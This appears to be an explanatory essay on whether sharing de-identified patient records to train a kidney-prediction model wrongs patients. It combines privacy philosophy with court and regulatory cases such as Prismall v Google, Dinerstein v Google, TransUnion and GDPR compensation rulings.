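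This argument applies well to training. The software compares its predictions about Ruth Keller with her record only to adjust the model's weights, and nobody comes to believe anything about her. The argument is less convincing for software that acts on what it processes. If an insurer's program raised her premium because of her record, it would hardly reassure her that no employee had read the record.

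Macnish thinks losing control can be harmful even when you lose no privacy. One reason is risk, which Macnish analyses by asking who would be harmed, who would benefit and who decides. While you hold your own diary, you fill all three roles. Once a stranger has it, she decides whether to sell your secrets and would keep the money, while you would suffer the consequences. Similarly, the kidney developer decides who may open the files and could profit from using them in other ways, while patients bear the risk of exposure. The contract and the deletion on day 90 reduce that risk.

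Macnish's other reason is that people who know someone else controls their information feel vulnerable and may stop speaking freely. This reason doesn't apply to the 100,000 patients, who know nothing about the transfer, but it could apply to later patients if the practice became known.

### Losing privacy and having a right violated

In *Untangling Privacy*, Skopek (2020) separates losing privacy from having a right to privacy violated. You lose privacy when other people learn something about you, but whether they violated your right depends on how they learned it. If the patient in the next bed can't help overhearing your diagnosis through the curtain, you have lost privacy, but he hasn't violated your right. If he had instead learned it by reading your chart while you slept, he would have violated your right, because he wasn't entitled to read the chart.

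Skopek (2016) argues in *Privacy in Numbers?* that a health prediction often causes no loss of privacy because it doesn't give anyone a justified true belief about the person. For example, if the kidney model gives a later patient a 30 percent risk, her doctor still doesn't know whether her kidneys will fail. Skopek adds that even a prediction that does produce knowledge is only an inference, and that inferring something about someone can't violate their privacy.

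Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, reaches a similar conclusion with an example about dialysis. Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home. Smith doesn't realise this reveals that his kidneys don't work, which he wouldn't want Tom to know. Mainz thinks Tom may infer this without violating Smith's right to privacy, because he obtained the facts legitimately and only reasoned from them. According to Mainz, the same is true if someone trains a model on legitimately obtained data and uses the model to draw the inference.

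This principle protects a doctor who runs the finished kidney model on a patient's record to treat her. It doesn't settle whether the developer did anything wrong, because it covers only legitimately obtained information, and whether the developer obtained its information legitimately is in dispute. Mainz also suggests that Tom would have obtained the facts illegitimately if he had asked for them knowing what they revealed, and knowing that Smith didn't realise this and would object. A hospital might face a similar criticism if it questioned patients about their symptoms while secretly planning to send the answers to a company.

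Inferences also limit how much a patient gains by controlling her own record. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, notes that machine learning can draw conclusions from seemingly irrelevant data, so people can't anticipate which data to protect. Even if Ruth Keller had kept her record out of the kidney project, the model could still score her risk on her next admission, using patterns from other people's records. To protect her from unwanted predictions, the law would have to restrict their use.

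Skopek goes further and denies that using someone's information without her consent violates a right to privacy. If that is correct, the original case may involve neither a loss nor a violation of privacy. The patients would then need a different complaint, such as betrayal, and a hospital could not answer it by addressing privacy alone.

Munch, by contrast, thinks someone can violate your right to privacy without learning anything. On this account, every violation is a form of inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps towards it. Installing the hidden camera counts because it gathers evidence about the man in the house. Someone who buys an X-ray device doesn't violate the right until they use it.

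The kidney developer was inquiring into what tends to happen before kidneys fail. Ruth Keller's record was part of the evidence, but she wasn't the subject of the inquiry. In variant (b), an engineer who opens the record to find out why the program rejected a row is inquiring into the program, while one who opens it out of curiosity about the patient is inquiring into her. Most people would probably judge the curious engineer more harshly, which the access view can't explain if both learned the same things.

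However, Munch's account is less clear when someone is careless. Munch extends it to cover a man who idly points an X-ray machine at a neighbour's wall, by including steps that could form part of an inquiry even if nobody intends one. Sending a company 100,000 detailed medical histories might be such a step, since someone could use them to investigate almost any of the patients. Munch also treats inquiry as only a necessary condition for violating the right, so showing that this transfer was wrongful would require a further argument.

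### Who receives the records, and for what

So far, it has made no difference whether the recipient was a company or a charity, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity takes the recipient into account. On her view, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which people gave it. For example, you tell your doctor how much you drink and your bank how much you owe, and you don't expect either to tell the other. To assess a flow, Nissenbaum asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. Price and Cohen, who apply this approach to medical data, also consider how often someone accesses the information and for what purpose.

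Suppose the hospital sends the same nameless file to three recipients, and only software processes it each time.

| Recipient | Purpose and terms | Fit with what patients probably expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another hospital | To improve the care it gives, with staff who owe patients confidentiality | Good |
| A university | To publish research, with approval from an ethics committee | Fairly good, especially if the hospital tells patients that it supports research |
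| A company | To build a product that it owns and, in variant (d), sells | Doubtful, unless the hospital has told patients |

The access view treats the three cases alike because nobody reads the file in any of them. Many patients would see a difference between them, judging by the lower support for companies in the UK pathology survey.

Even so, a majority in that survey also supported development by companies, so it is hard to say that there is a settled norm against it. Even if sharing de-identified records with companies is now ordinary practice, as a hospital might argue, patients can hardly have given information under a norm they had never heard of. Accepting treatment doesn't show that they agree to the practice either, because, as the philosopher Carissa Véliz points out, patients who want adequate care have little choice but to give up sensitive information.

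Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified, even if it breaks existing norms, when it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old arrangement did. A hospital's purpose is to look after people's health, so there would be a good case for sharing records to develop a kidney model that saved lives, even if a company built it. Sharing them secretly would still count against the hospital, because it could weaken patients' trust in their doctors.

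Variant (c) is easier to judge on this approach. The hospital set the terms when it promised to ask first, so it broke them whether it sent the file to a company or a university. In variant (b), the engineer's reading is a further breach if patients agreed only to processing by software. Some patients might accept that more readily than having a stranger read about their illness.

### Whether removing names ends the patient's claim

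On one view, if the file contains no names and nobody can restore them, patients have no claim over it, because it no longer describes anyone in particular. The English judges in *Source Informatics* took roughly this position. This position also fits the access view, since the engineer in variant (b) could read all about a woman born in 1961 without being able to identify her as Ruth Keller.

But someone can invade your privacy without knowing who you are. Foos's guests would hardly have felt better if they had learned that he never looked at the motel register. In an interview for Stanford CIS's *Q&A*, Ryan Calo discusses companies that track people online and defend themselves by saying they don't know who those people are. He imagines a government system that searches everything and sends a message whenever someone mentions using marijuana. He thinks the government couldn't excuse this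 by saying, "I didn't know it was you."

Both examples differ from the original kidney case, in which nobody sees anything and the developer sends nothing to the patients. Foos saw his guests' bodies, and the government's system contacted people about what they had said. Variant (b) is closer to the motel case, particularly if the records include doctors' notes, because an account of someone's breakdown is intimate even without her name. Removing names therefore answers much of a complaint about being known, but perhaps not all of it if a person reads the records.

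The other view is that the patient was objecting to how her record was used. Suppose the company trained a program on the same nameless file to help insurers turn away people whose kidneys were likely to fail. Ruth Keller might say that she wanted no part in it, and that objection would stand even if nobody knew her record had been used. Part of the Havasupai donors' complaint was similar. They hadn't agreed to research into the tribe's migrations, and taking their names off the blood samples wouldn't have changed that.

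But an objection to use can rule out too much. A table showing that 610 of 5,200 women had a creatinine above 1.5 includes Ruth Keller's result. If she could veto every use of the table, hospitals could hardly count their patients. Her claim over the table must therefore be weaker than her claim over her record, plausibly because the record describes her in detail, whereas leaving her out of the table would change its totals by one at most.

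By that measure, if Stibbe and colleagues' results hold for a model trained on coded records, its weights are much closer to the table than to the record. Ruth Keller would have a stronger claim against the hospital for sending her record than against a doctor who uses the finished model.

The insurers' program doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because Ruth Keller's contribution to its weights would be just as small. Anyone can object to a program that turns sick people away, including people whose records the company never had. But Keller can also object to having been made to help, regardless of how much of her record the program retains. Few patients would feel this way about a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury, but the hospital can't identify any who would unless it tells its patients about the project.

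## How courts and regulators treat access without proven harm

Patients who object to a transfer can complain to a regulator or go to court. Two transfers to Google and DeepMind led to important rulings. The London transfer involved named records, as in variant (a), while the Chicago transfer involved records without names and so is closer to the original case. The patients lost both times, but for different reasons.

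### The Royal Free's records

*Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) describes how the Royal Free, a London trust with three hospitals, agreed in September 2015 to share records with Google so that DeepMind could build Streams, an app to warn doctors about acute kidney injury. The next month it sent DeepMind a batch of old records and a live feed of new ones, covering about 1.6 million patients, none of whom were told. The data could include a patient's name, address and test results, and sometimes doctors' notes.

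Streams used no AI. It applied a fixed set of NHS rules to changes in a patient's creatinine, according to the earlier High Court judgment, *Prismall v Google* (2023). But the agreement allowed broader work on diagnosis, and in October 2015 the companies applied for ethics approval to predict kidney injury with machine learning. Google said it had dropped the broader project and had never used the records for it. The patients' lawyers couldn't disprove this, but complained that Google gave little detail about when or why it had changed its plans.

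The two sides also disagreed about how many patients' records the testing involved. Google's witness said that DeepMind had built Streams with made-up data, and that hospital clinicians had then compared the app's alerts with their own diagnoses for 200 to 300 kidney patients. The Information Commissioner had found that DeepMind processed all 1.6 million patients' records for safety testing. Both could be right, because software had loaded everyone's records into the app but, on Google's account, the testers opened only a few hundred. The High Court accepted Google's figure, and the Court of Appeal didn't settle the point because it didn't affect the result.

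A few DeepMind staff later saw patients' data, as in variant (b). They looked at records when a clinician reported a fault, probably less than once a month, and checked the data of 10 to 15 patients at each update.

The agreement required DeepMind to return all identifiable data by 29 September 2017 and destroy whatever was left. By then doctors were using the Streams app on the wards, and it still needed records. The hospital had DeepMind delete the oldest data in 2016–17 and delete everything from before 2018 in November 2019. The hospital had stopped using the app by January 2023. A deletion date agreed at the start may therefore have little effect if the product goes into daily use.

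### What the Information Commissioner did

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. The ICO's announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), explains that patients had not been properly informed and would not have expected the hospital to use their information as it did. The Commissioner didn't have to show that the breach had harmed anyone.

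The hospital agreed to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would respect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. It did not have to stop using Streams or pay a fine. At the time, the Commissioner could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, doubts that this breach would have qualified.

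The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing the app was part of caring for patients. The National Data Guardian disagreed. DeepMind admitted that it had thought of its work as technology for clinicians and not as something that had to be accountable to patients, and wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

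### Why 1.6 million patients couldn't sue together

England has no purpose-built class action except in competition law. One person can sue on behalf of many others, but only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Richard Lloyd brought such a claim after Google secretly tracked about four million iPhone users. He sought the same sum for each user, without assessing individual circumstances. The suggested figure was £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

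In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected Lloyd's claim for compensation under the Data Protection Act 1998. The Act gave compensation to people who suffered damage "by reason of" a breach. The judges took this to mean that the damage had to be separate from the breach, such as financial loss or distress. Loss of control over data was not enough. Lloyd also had to show what Google had done with the data of each person he represented, which he had not tried to do.

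Andrew Prismall, who had been treated extensively at the Royal Free, had started a similar data protection claim against Google and DeepMind. He dropped it after the *Lloyd* ruling and sued for misuse of private information instead. Judges created this type of claim separately from data protection law, and it can compensate someone for loss of control alone. In 2015, for example, victims of phone hacking by Mirror Group newspapers won damages for the intrusion as well as for their distress.

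To win, a claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy that no competing interest outweighs. The intrusion must also be serious enough, which depends on the facts. Prismall's lawyers therefore had to leave out the facts that made some patients' claims stronger than others, and argue the case of the patient with the weakest claim, whom the parties called the "lowest common denominator".

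The High Court judge, Heather Williams, described a hypothetical patient who goes to the emergency department once, gives the receptionist his name and part of his address, and leaves before anyone treats him. He has no sensitive condition and has already posted about the visit on social media. DeepMind stores this information securely for up to a year before the app needs it, nobody looks at it, and he isn't upset. Williams decided that he had no realistic chance of winning and that any damages would be nominal. The whole action failed because it required every patient to have a viable claim.

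Few of the 1.6 million patients can have been much like this man, since the audit found an average of more than 100 messages per patient. But Prismall couldn't rely on that average, and the number of patients didn't help his case.

The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024. It agreed that patients normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes. Google had pointed to press interviews in which Prismall and another patient discussed their treatment to help the public, an argument the judges called "not an attractive one". The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if brought in time, but the usual limit is six years, so many were probably too late.

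The court could instead have decided first whether Google had acted unlawfully, and left patients to claim individually afterwards. Neither Lloyd nor Prismall proposed this. In *Lloyd*, the Supreme Court assumed this was because proving each person's loss would have made the case uneconomic. A kidney patient with years of detailed notes might have won damages for loss of control, but probably not enough to justify the legal fees.

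### The University of Chicago's records

The American case, *Dinerstein v. Google*, began with an agreement that the University of Chicago and Google signed in December 2016. According to the appeal court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the university gave Google the records of adult patients treated between January 2010 and June 2016 to train models that predict patients' medical needs. The university removed direct identifiers but left in the dates of treatment. The agreement barred Google from identifying anyone. In return for the records, the university got a permanent licence to use the models for its own non-commercial research.

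Matt Dinerstein stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015. Each time, he received a privacy notice promising that the university would get written permission before selling medical information. He also signed a form acknowledging that the university might share his information for research and that he wouldn't be paid. He argued that the transfer broke the hospital's promises, which makes his case close to variant (c), although the hospital denied breaking any.

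A trial judge dismissed Dinerstein's claims, mostly because they didn't meet the requirements of Illinois law. In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, dismissed them because he had no standing. He had not shown the concrete injury a federal court needs before it can hear a case. The court therefore never decided whether the licence was a form of payment, which might have made the transfer a sale.

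Dinerstein had suggested several injuries:

- **Loss of privacy.** The judges found no case in which sharing anonymised information had counted as a public disclosure of private facts, and doubted that it could injure anyone.
- **The risk of identification.** Dinerstein's phone had sent Google his location, which the company could have matched with the dates in his record. But the contract forbade this, and he didn't allege that Google had tried or intended to do it.
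- **Money.** He said he had paid for confidentiality that he didn't get. The judges thought it implausible that the hospital charged a separate fee for it.
- **A share of the benefit.** He said he was owed something for the licence. But Illinois patients don't own their records, and the hospital's gain was not his loss.

Dinerstein's remaining argument was that the broken promise itself injured him. American courts used to hear claims for breach of contract even if the claimant had lost nothing, and could award a nominal sum. The Seventh Circuit accepted this for the sake of argument but thought that newer Supreme Court rulings had ended the practice in federal courts. It read those rulings to mean that a breach of contract violates a legal right but isn't a concrete injury unless it causes further harm. The court said Dinerstein was trying "to challenge the lawfulness of an event that caused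 him no harm".

### The rule on concrete injury

The main precedent was the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. By five votes to four, the court allowed only those 1,853 people to claim damages for the false label. The other 6,332 had the same label in their files, but no business had received it. The majority compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer.

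As the Federalist Society summarises the test, a claimant's injury must resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. In a footnote, the majority added that for this kind of claim, someone must usually have read the document, not merely processed it. This requirement is close to the access view of privacy, and it suggests that a federal court would treat variant (b) differently from the original case, at least if the records still included names.

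Courts still apply the test strictly. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's movements on a pet-supplies website. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court on the west coast, held that she had no standing to sue. It saw little difference between the recording and a shop assistant watching customers.

But federal courts disagree about whether a broken promise alone is enough to sue over. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled that a breach of contract is enough for standing. A patient in variant (c) might therefore be able to sue in federal court in Houston but not in Chicago. She could also try a state court, which doesn't have to follow the federal rule. In Illinois that might not help her, because the trial judge in Dinerstein's case thought the state's contract law required a financial loss.

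### *Source Informatics* and the pharmacist's conscience

In *Source Informatics*, the case about anonymised prescription data, the English judges reached a similar result by asking whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. They decided that it would not, and did not ask whether patients had been injured.

The test concerns the person who holds the information, so a patient doesn't have to prove harm. But the ruling came before the Human Rights Act took effect in 2000 and before the courts developed the claim for misuse of private information. Prismall's case covered only identifiable records, so it didn't address whether patients have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records without names.

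### Compensation under the GDPR

The GDPR entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage" as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice has clarified what this means in a series of rulings, the first in May 2023. That case concerned Austria's postal company, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies. A man whom it had linked to a particular party sought €1,000 because he felt upset and exposed, although the company had not passed the estimate on. The court ruled that he had to show both a breach and some damage resulting from it, but that the damage didn't have to be serious.

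Later rulings explained what can count as damage:

- In December 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court accepted that fear of misuse can be damage if the fear is well founded.
- In January 2024 it considered a German shop that had handed a customer's documents to someone else and got them back within half an hour. If nobody had read them, a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough.
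- In October 2024 it ruled that even a temporary loss of control can be enough, as long as the person shows that she really suffered damage, however small.
- In September 2025 it added that annoyance can count. A German bank had sent a job applicant's message about his salary to the wrong person.

The German shop's mistake is almost the same as the story of the diary in the café, and the court's decision fits the access view. The October 2024 ruling is closer to the control view, but it concerned a Bulgarian public register that had put a woman's details online, where anyone could read them.

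Awards for such damage are small. In November 2024, in a case about strangers who had collected Facebook users' data, Germany's highest civil court accepted loss of control as damage in itself and suggested about €100 in compensation. In January 2025, the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because a European Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States.

If the hospital in the worked case were in the EU, its failure to inform patients would probably be a breach. A patient who found out and was upset might win a similar sum, though the hospital would argue that nobody had read her record. A patient who never found out would have no distress to prove and no reason to sue, so the hospital would probably pay less compensation if fewer patients found out.

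### The English dispute over small claims

The leading recent case in England arose after the pension administrator Paymaster mistakenly posted police officers' annual statements to old addresses in 2019. The statements contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. More than 400 officers sued, but only 14 had an arguable case that someone had opened the envelope and read the statement. The High Court threw out the other claims as a "near miss", comparing the officers to a pedestrian almost hit by a lorry.

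The Court of Appeal reversed this in August 2025. In *Farley v Paymaster*, Warby (2025) explains that sending someone's data to the wrong address can break data protection law even if nobody reads the letter. The officers didn't have to show that their damage was serious, but they did need a well-founded fear of misuse, which lower courts would have to examine case by case. Curtain and Foster (2025) note in *Court of Appeal confirms no de minimis principle applies* that claims for misuse of private information must still meet a threshold of seriousness. Patients in Prismall's position might therefore do better suing under current data protection law than for misuse of private information, as he did.

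The officers had also asked for damages for loss of control, but dropped that claim after *Lloyd*. It is unclear whether they needed to, since *Lloyd* concerned the 1998 Act and not the UK GDPR that replaced it.

Paymaster appealed. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* lists a hearing on 7 and 8 October 2026 on whether claims must meet a threshold of seriousness. The court had not published a decision by late November. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries*, reports fears that companies will face many minor claims if there is no threshold. Crane (2026), in *Group data breach trial underway in High Court*, reports that a seven-day trial is under way in another group claim, over a 2023 cyberattack by the criminal group Cl0p.

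### Fixed sums

Some American laws set damages for each violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove a loss. Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act allows $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019, the state's highest court ruled under a similar law on fingerprints and face scans that people can sue without any injury beyond the violation itself.

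Patients have sued Tempus AI, a company that develops AI for medicine, under the genetic privacy act. Tempus bought the testing laboratory Ambry Genetics in 2025, and the patients allege that it obtained and shared Ambry's test results without the written consent the act requires. A similar claim against the investment firm Blackstone, which had bought the DNA testing company Ancestry, failed in 2023. The Seventh Circuit ruled that the purchase alone didn't show that Blackstone had made Ancestry disclose its customers' results. The patients suing Tempus will probably need evidence of what it did with their data.

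California's wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. In August 2025, a jury found that Meta broke this law by collecting what women entered into Flo, a period-tracking app.

The next table applies several of these sums to 100,000 people. The patients in the worked case might not be entitled to any of them.

| Basis | Per person | For 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German court's suggestion for loss of control | €100 | €10 million |
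| EU General Court's 2025 award | €400 | €40 million |
| Lloyd's claim, which failed | £750 | £75 million |
| Illinois genetic privacy act, negligent breach | $2,500 | $250 million |
| California wiretapping law, one violation each | $5,000 | $500 million |
| Illinois genetic privacy act, intentional breach | $15,000 | $1.5 billion |

Fixed sums make small claims worth bringing, but they can be far out of proportion to what happened. A penalty of $1.5 billion could close a hospital and leave its patients worse off. The laws also tend to cover only particular kinds of data. The genetic privacy act protects test results that can be traced to a person, so it wouldn't help patients whose records had been properly de-identified. In federal court, the claimant has to show a concrete injury even if the state law doesn't require one.

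### Fees and regulators' orders

English courts can also make someone who uses another person's property without permission pay a reasonable fee, even if the owner lost nothing. If your neighbour takes your bicycle without asking, she might owe you the cost of hiring one. Lloyd's lawyers tried to apply this rule to data. The Supreme Court said the fee depends on how much someone used the data, so a person who can't show any use would get nothing. The developer in the worked case used every record, but patients would first have to persuade a court to treat the records like property, which both *Source Informatics* and Dinerstein's case make difficult.

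A regulator can act even if nobody has brought a claim. Under the UK GDPR, the Commissioner no longer has to show likely damage or distress before imposing a fine, and the maximum has risen to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commissioner has preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, because a fine would take money from the services they provide. In the United States, the FTC generally has to show substantial injury to call a practice unfair, but not to call it deceptive. The FTC would therefore find it easier to act against a company that broke a promise to patients than against one that had promised nothing. It has sometimes made companies delete their models.

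Orders like these suit cases where everyone affected has the same small complaint. The Royal Free's patients got more from the Commissioner than from the courts, because the hospital had to change how it ran such projects. But patients can't make a regulator act, and they usually receive no compensation when it does.

### Whether claimants should have to prove harm

Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, two American privacy scholars, think courts demand proof of harm too often. In *Standing and Privacy Harms*, their response to the *TransUnion* ruling, they object to judges dismissing lawsuits that Congress had expressly allowed. Congress often relies on private lawsuits to enforce a law because regulators can't pursue every violation. If courts refuse to hear those lawsuits, companies can break parts of the law with little risk.

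In a longer 2022 article, they argued that courts also misunderstand the harm privacy violations cause. Each person may suffer only a little anxiety or inconvenience, or a risk that may not materialise for years, but the total harm can be large when a company does this to millions of people. They argued that courts should recognise more kinds of harm, including loss of control.

Their more radical proposal is to match the harm requirement to the purpose of the lawsuit. A court would ask what a claimant lost if she wants compensation, but not if the purpose is to deter companies or make them obey the law. Under this approach, Dinerstein might not have received any money, but a court could have decided whether the hospital had broken its promise and, if so, ordered it to keep that promise in future.

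The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, and judges cite this limit when they refuse to hear claims without proven harm. The majority in *TransUnion* thought that supervising companies' general compliance with the law was a job for the government, which answers to voters, and not for private claimants and their lawyers, who don't. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed, arguing that courts had traditionally heard claims from people whose own legal rights were violated, even if they could show no further injury. His argument is strong when a hospital breaks a contract with a patient, because a patient who enforces a promise made to her isn't supervising the hospital on the public's behalf.

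The other reasons are practical. Without a threshold, courts could spend days on claims worth less than the cost of the hearing, and lawyers and funders might take much of the money. Damages for a minor breach could also be ruinous, as the sums in the table show. These are good reasons to limit damages, but weaker reasons to refuse to rule on whether the hospital acted lawfully. Citron and Solove's proposal would avoid most of the cost if patients could ask for an order without damages.

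Someone would still have to pay for such a case. Lloyd could have asked the English courts for a ruling on Google's conduct but didn't, presumably because a ruling without damages earns a funder nothing. A legislature that wanted patients to bring these cases would have to cover their legal costs or let a patients' organisation sue on their behalf. The patients would also have to know about the transfer, and in the worked case nobody has told them.
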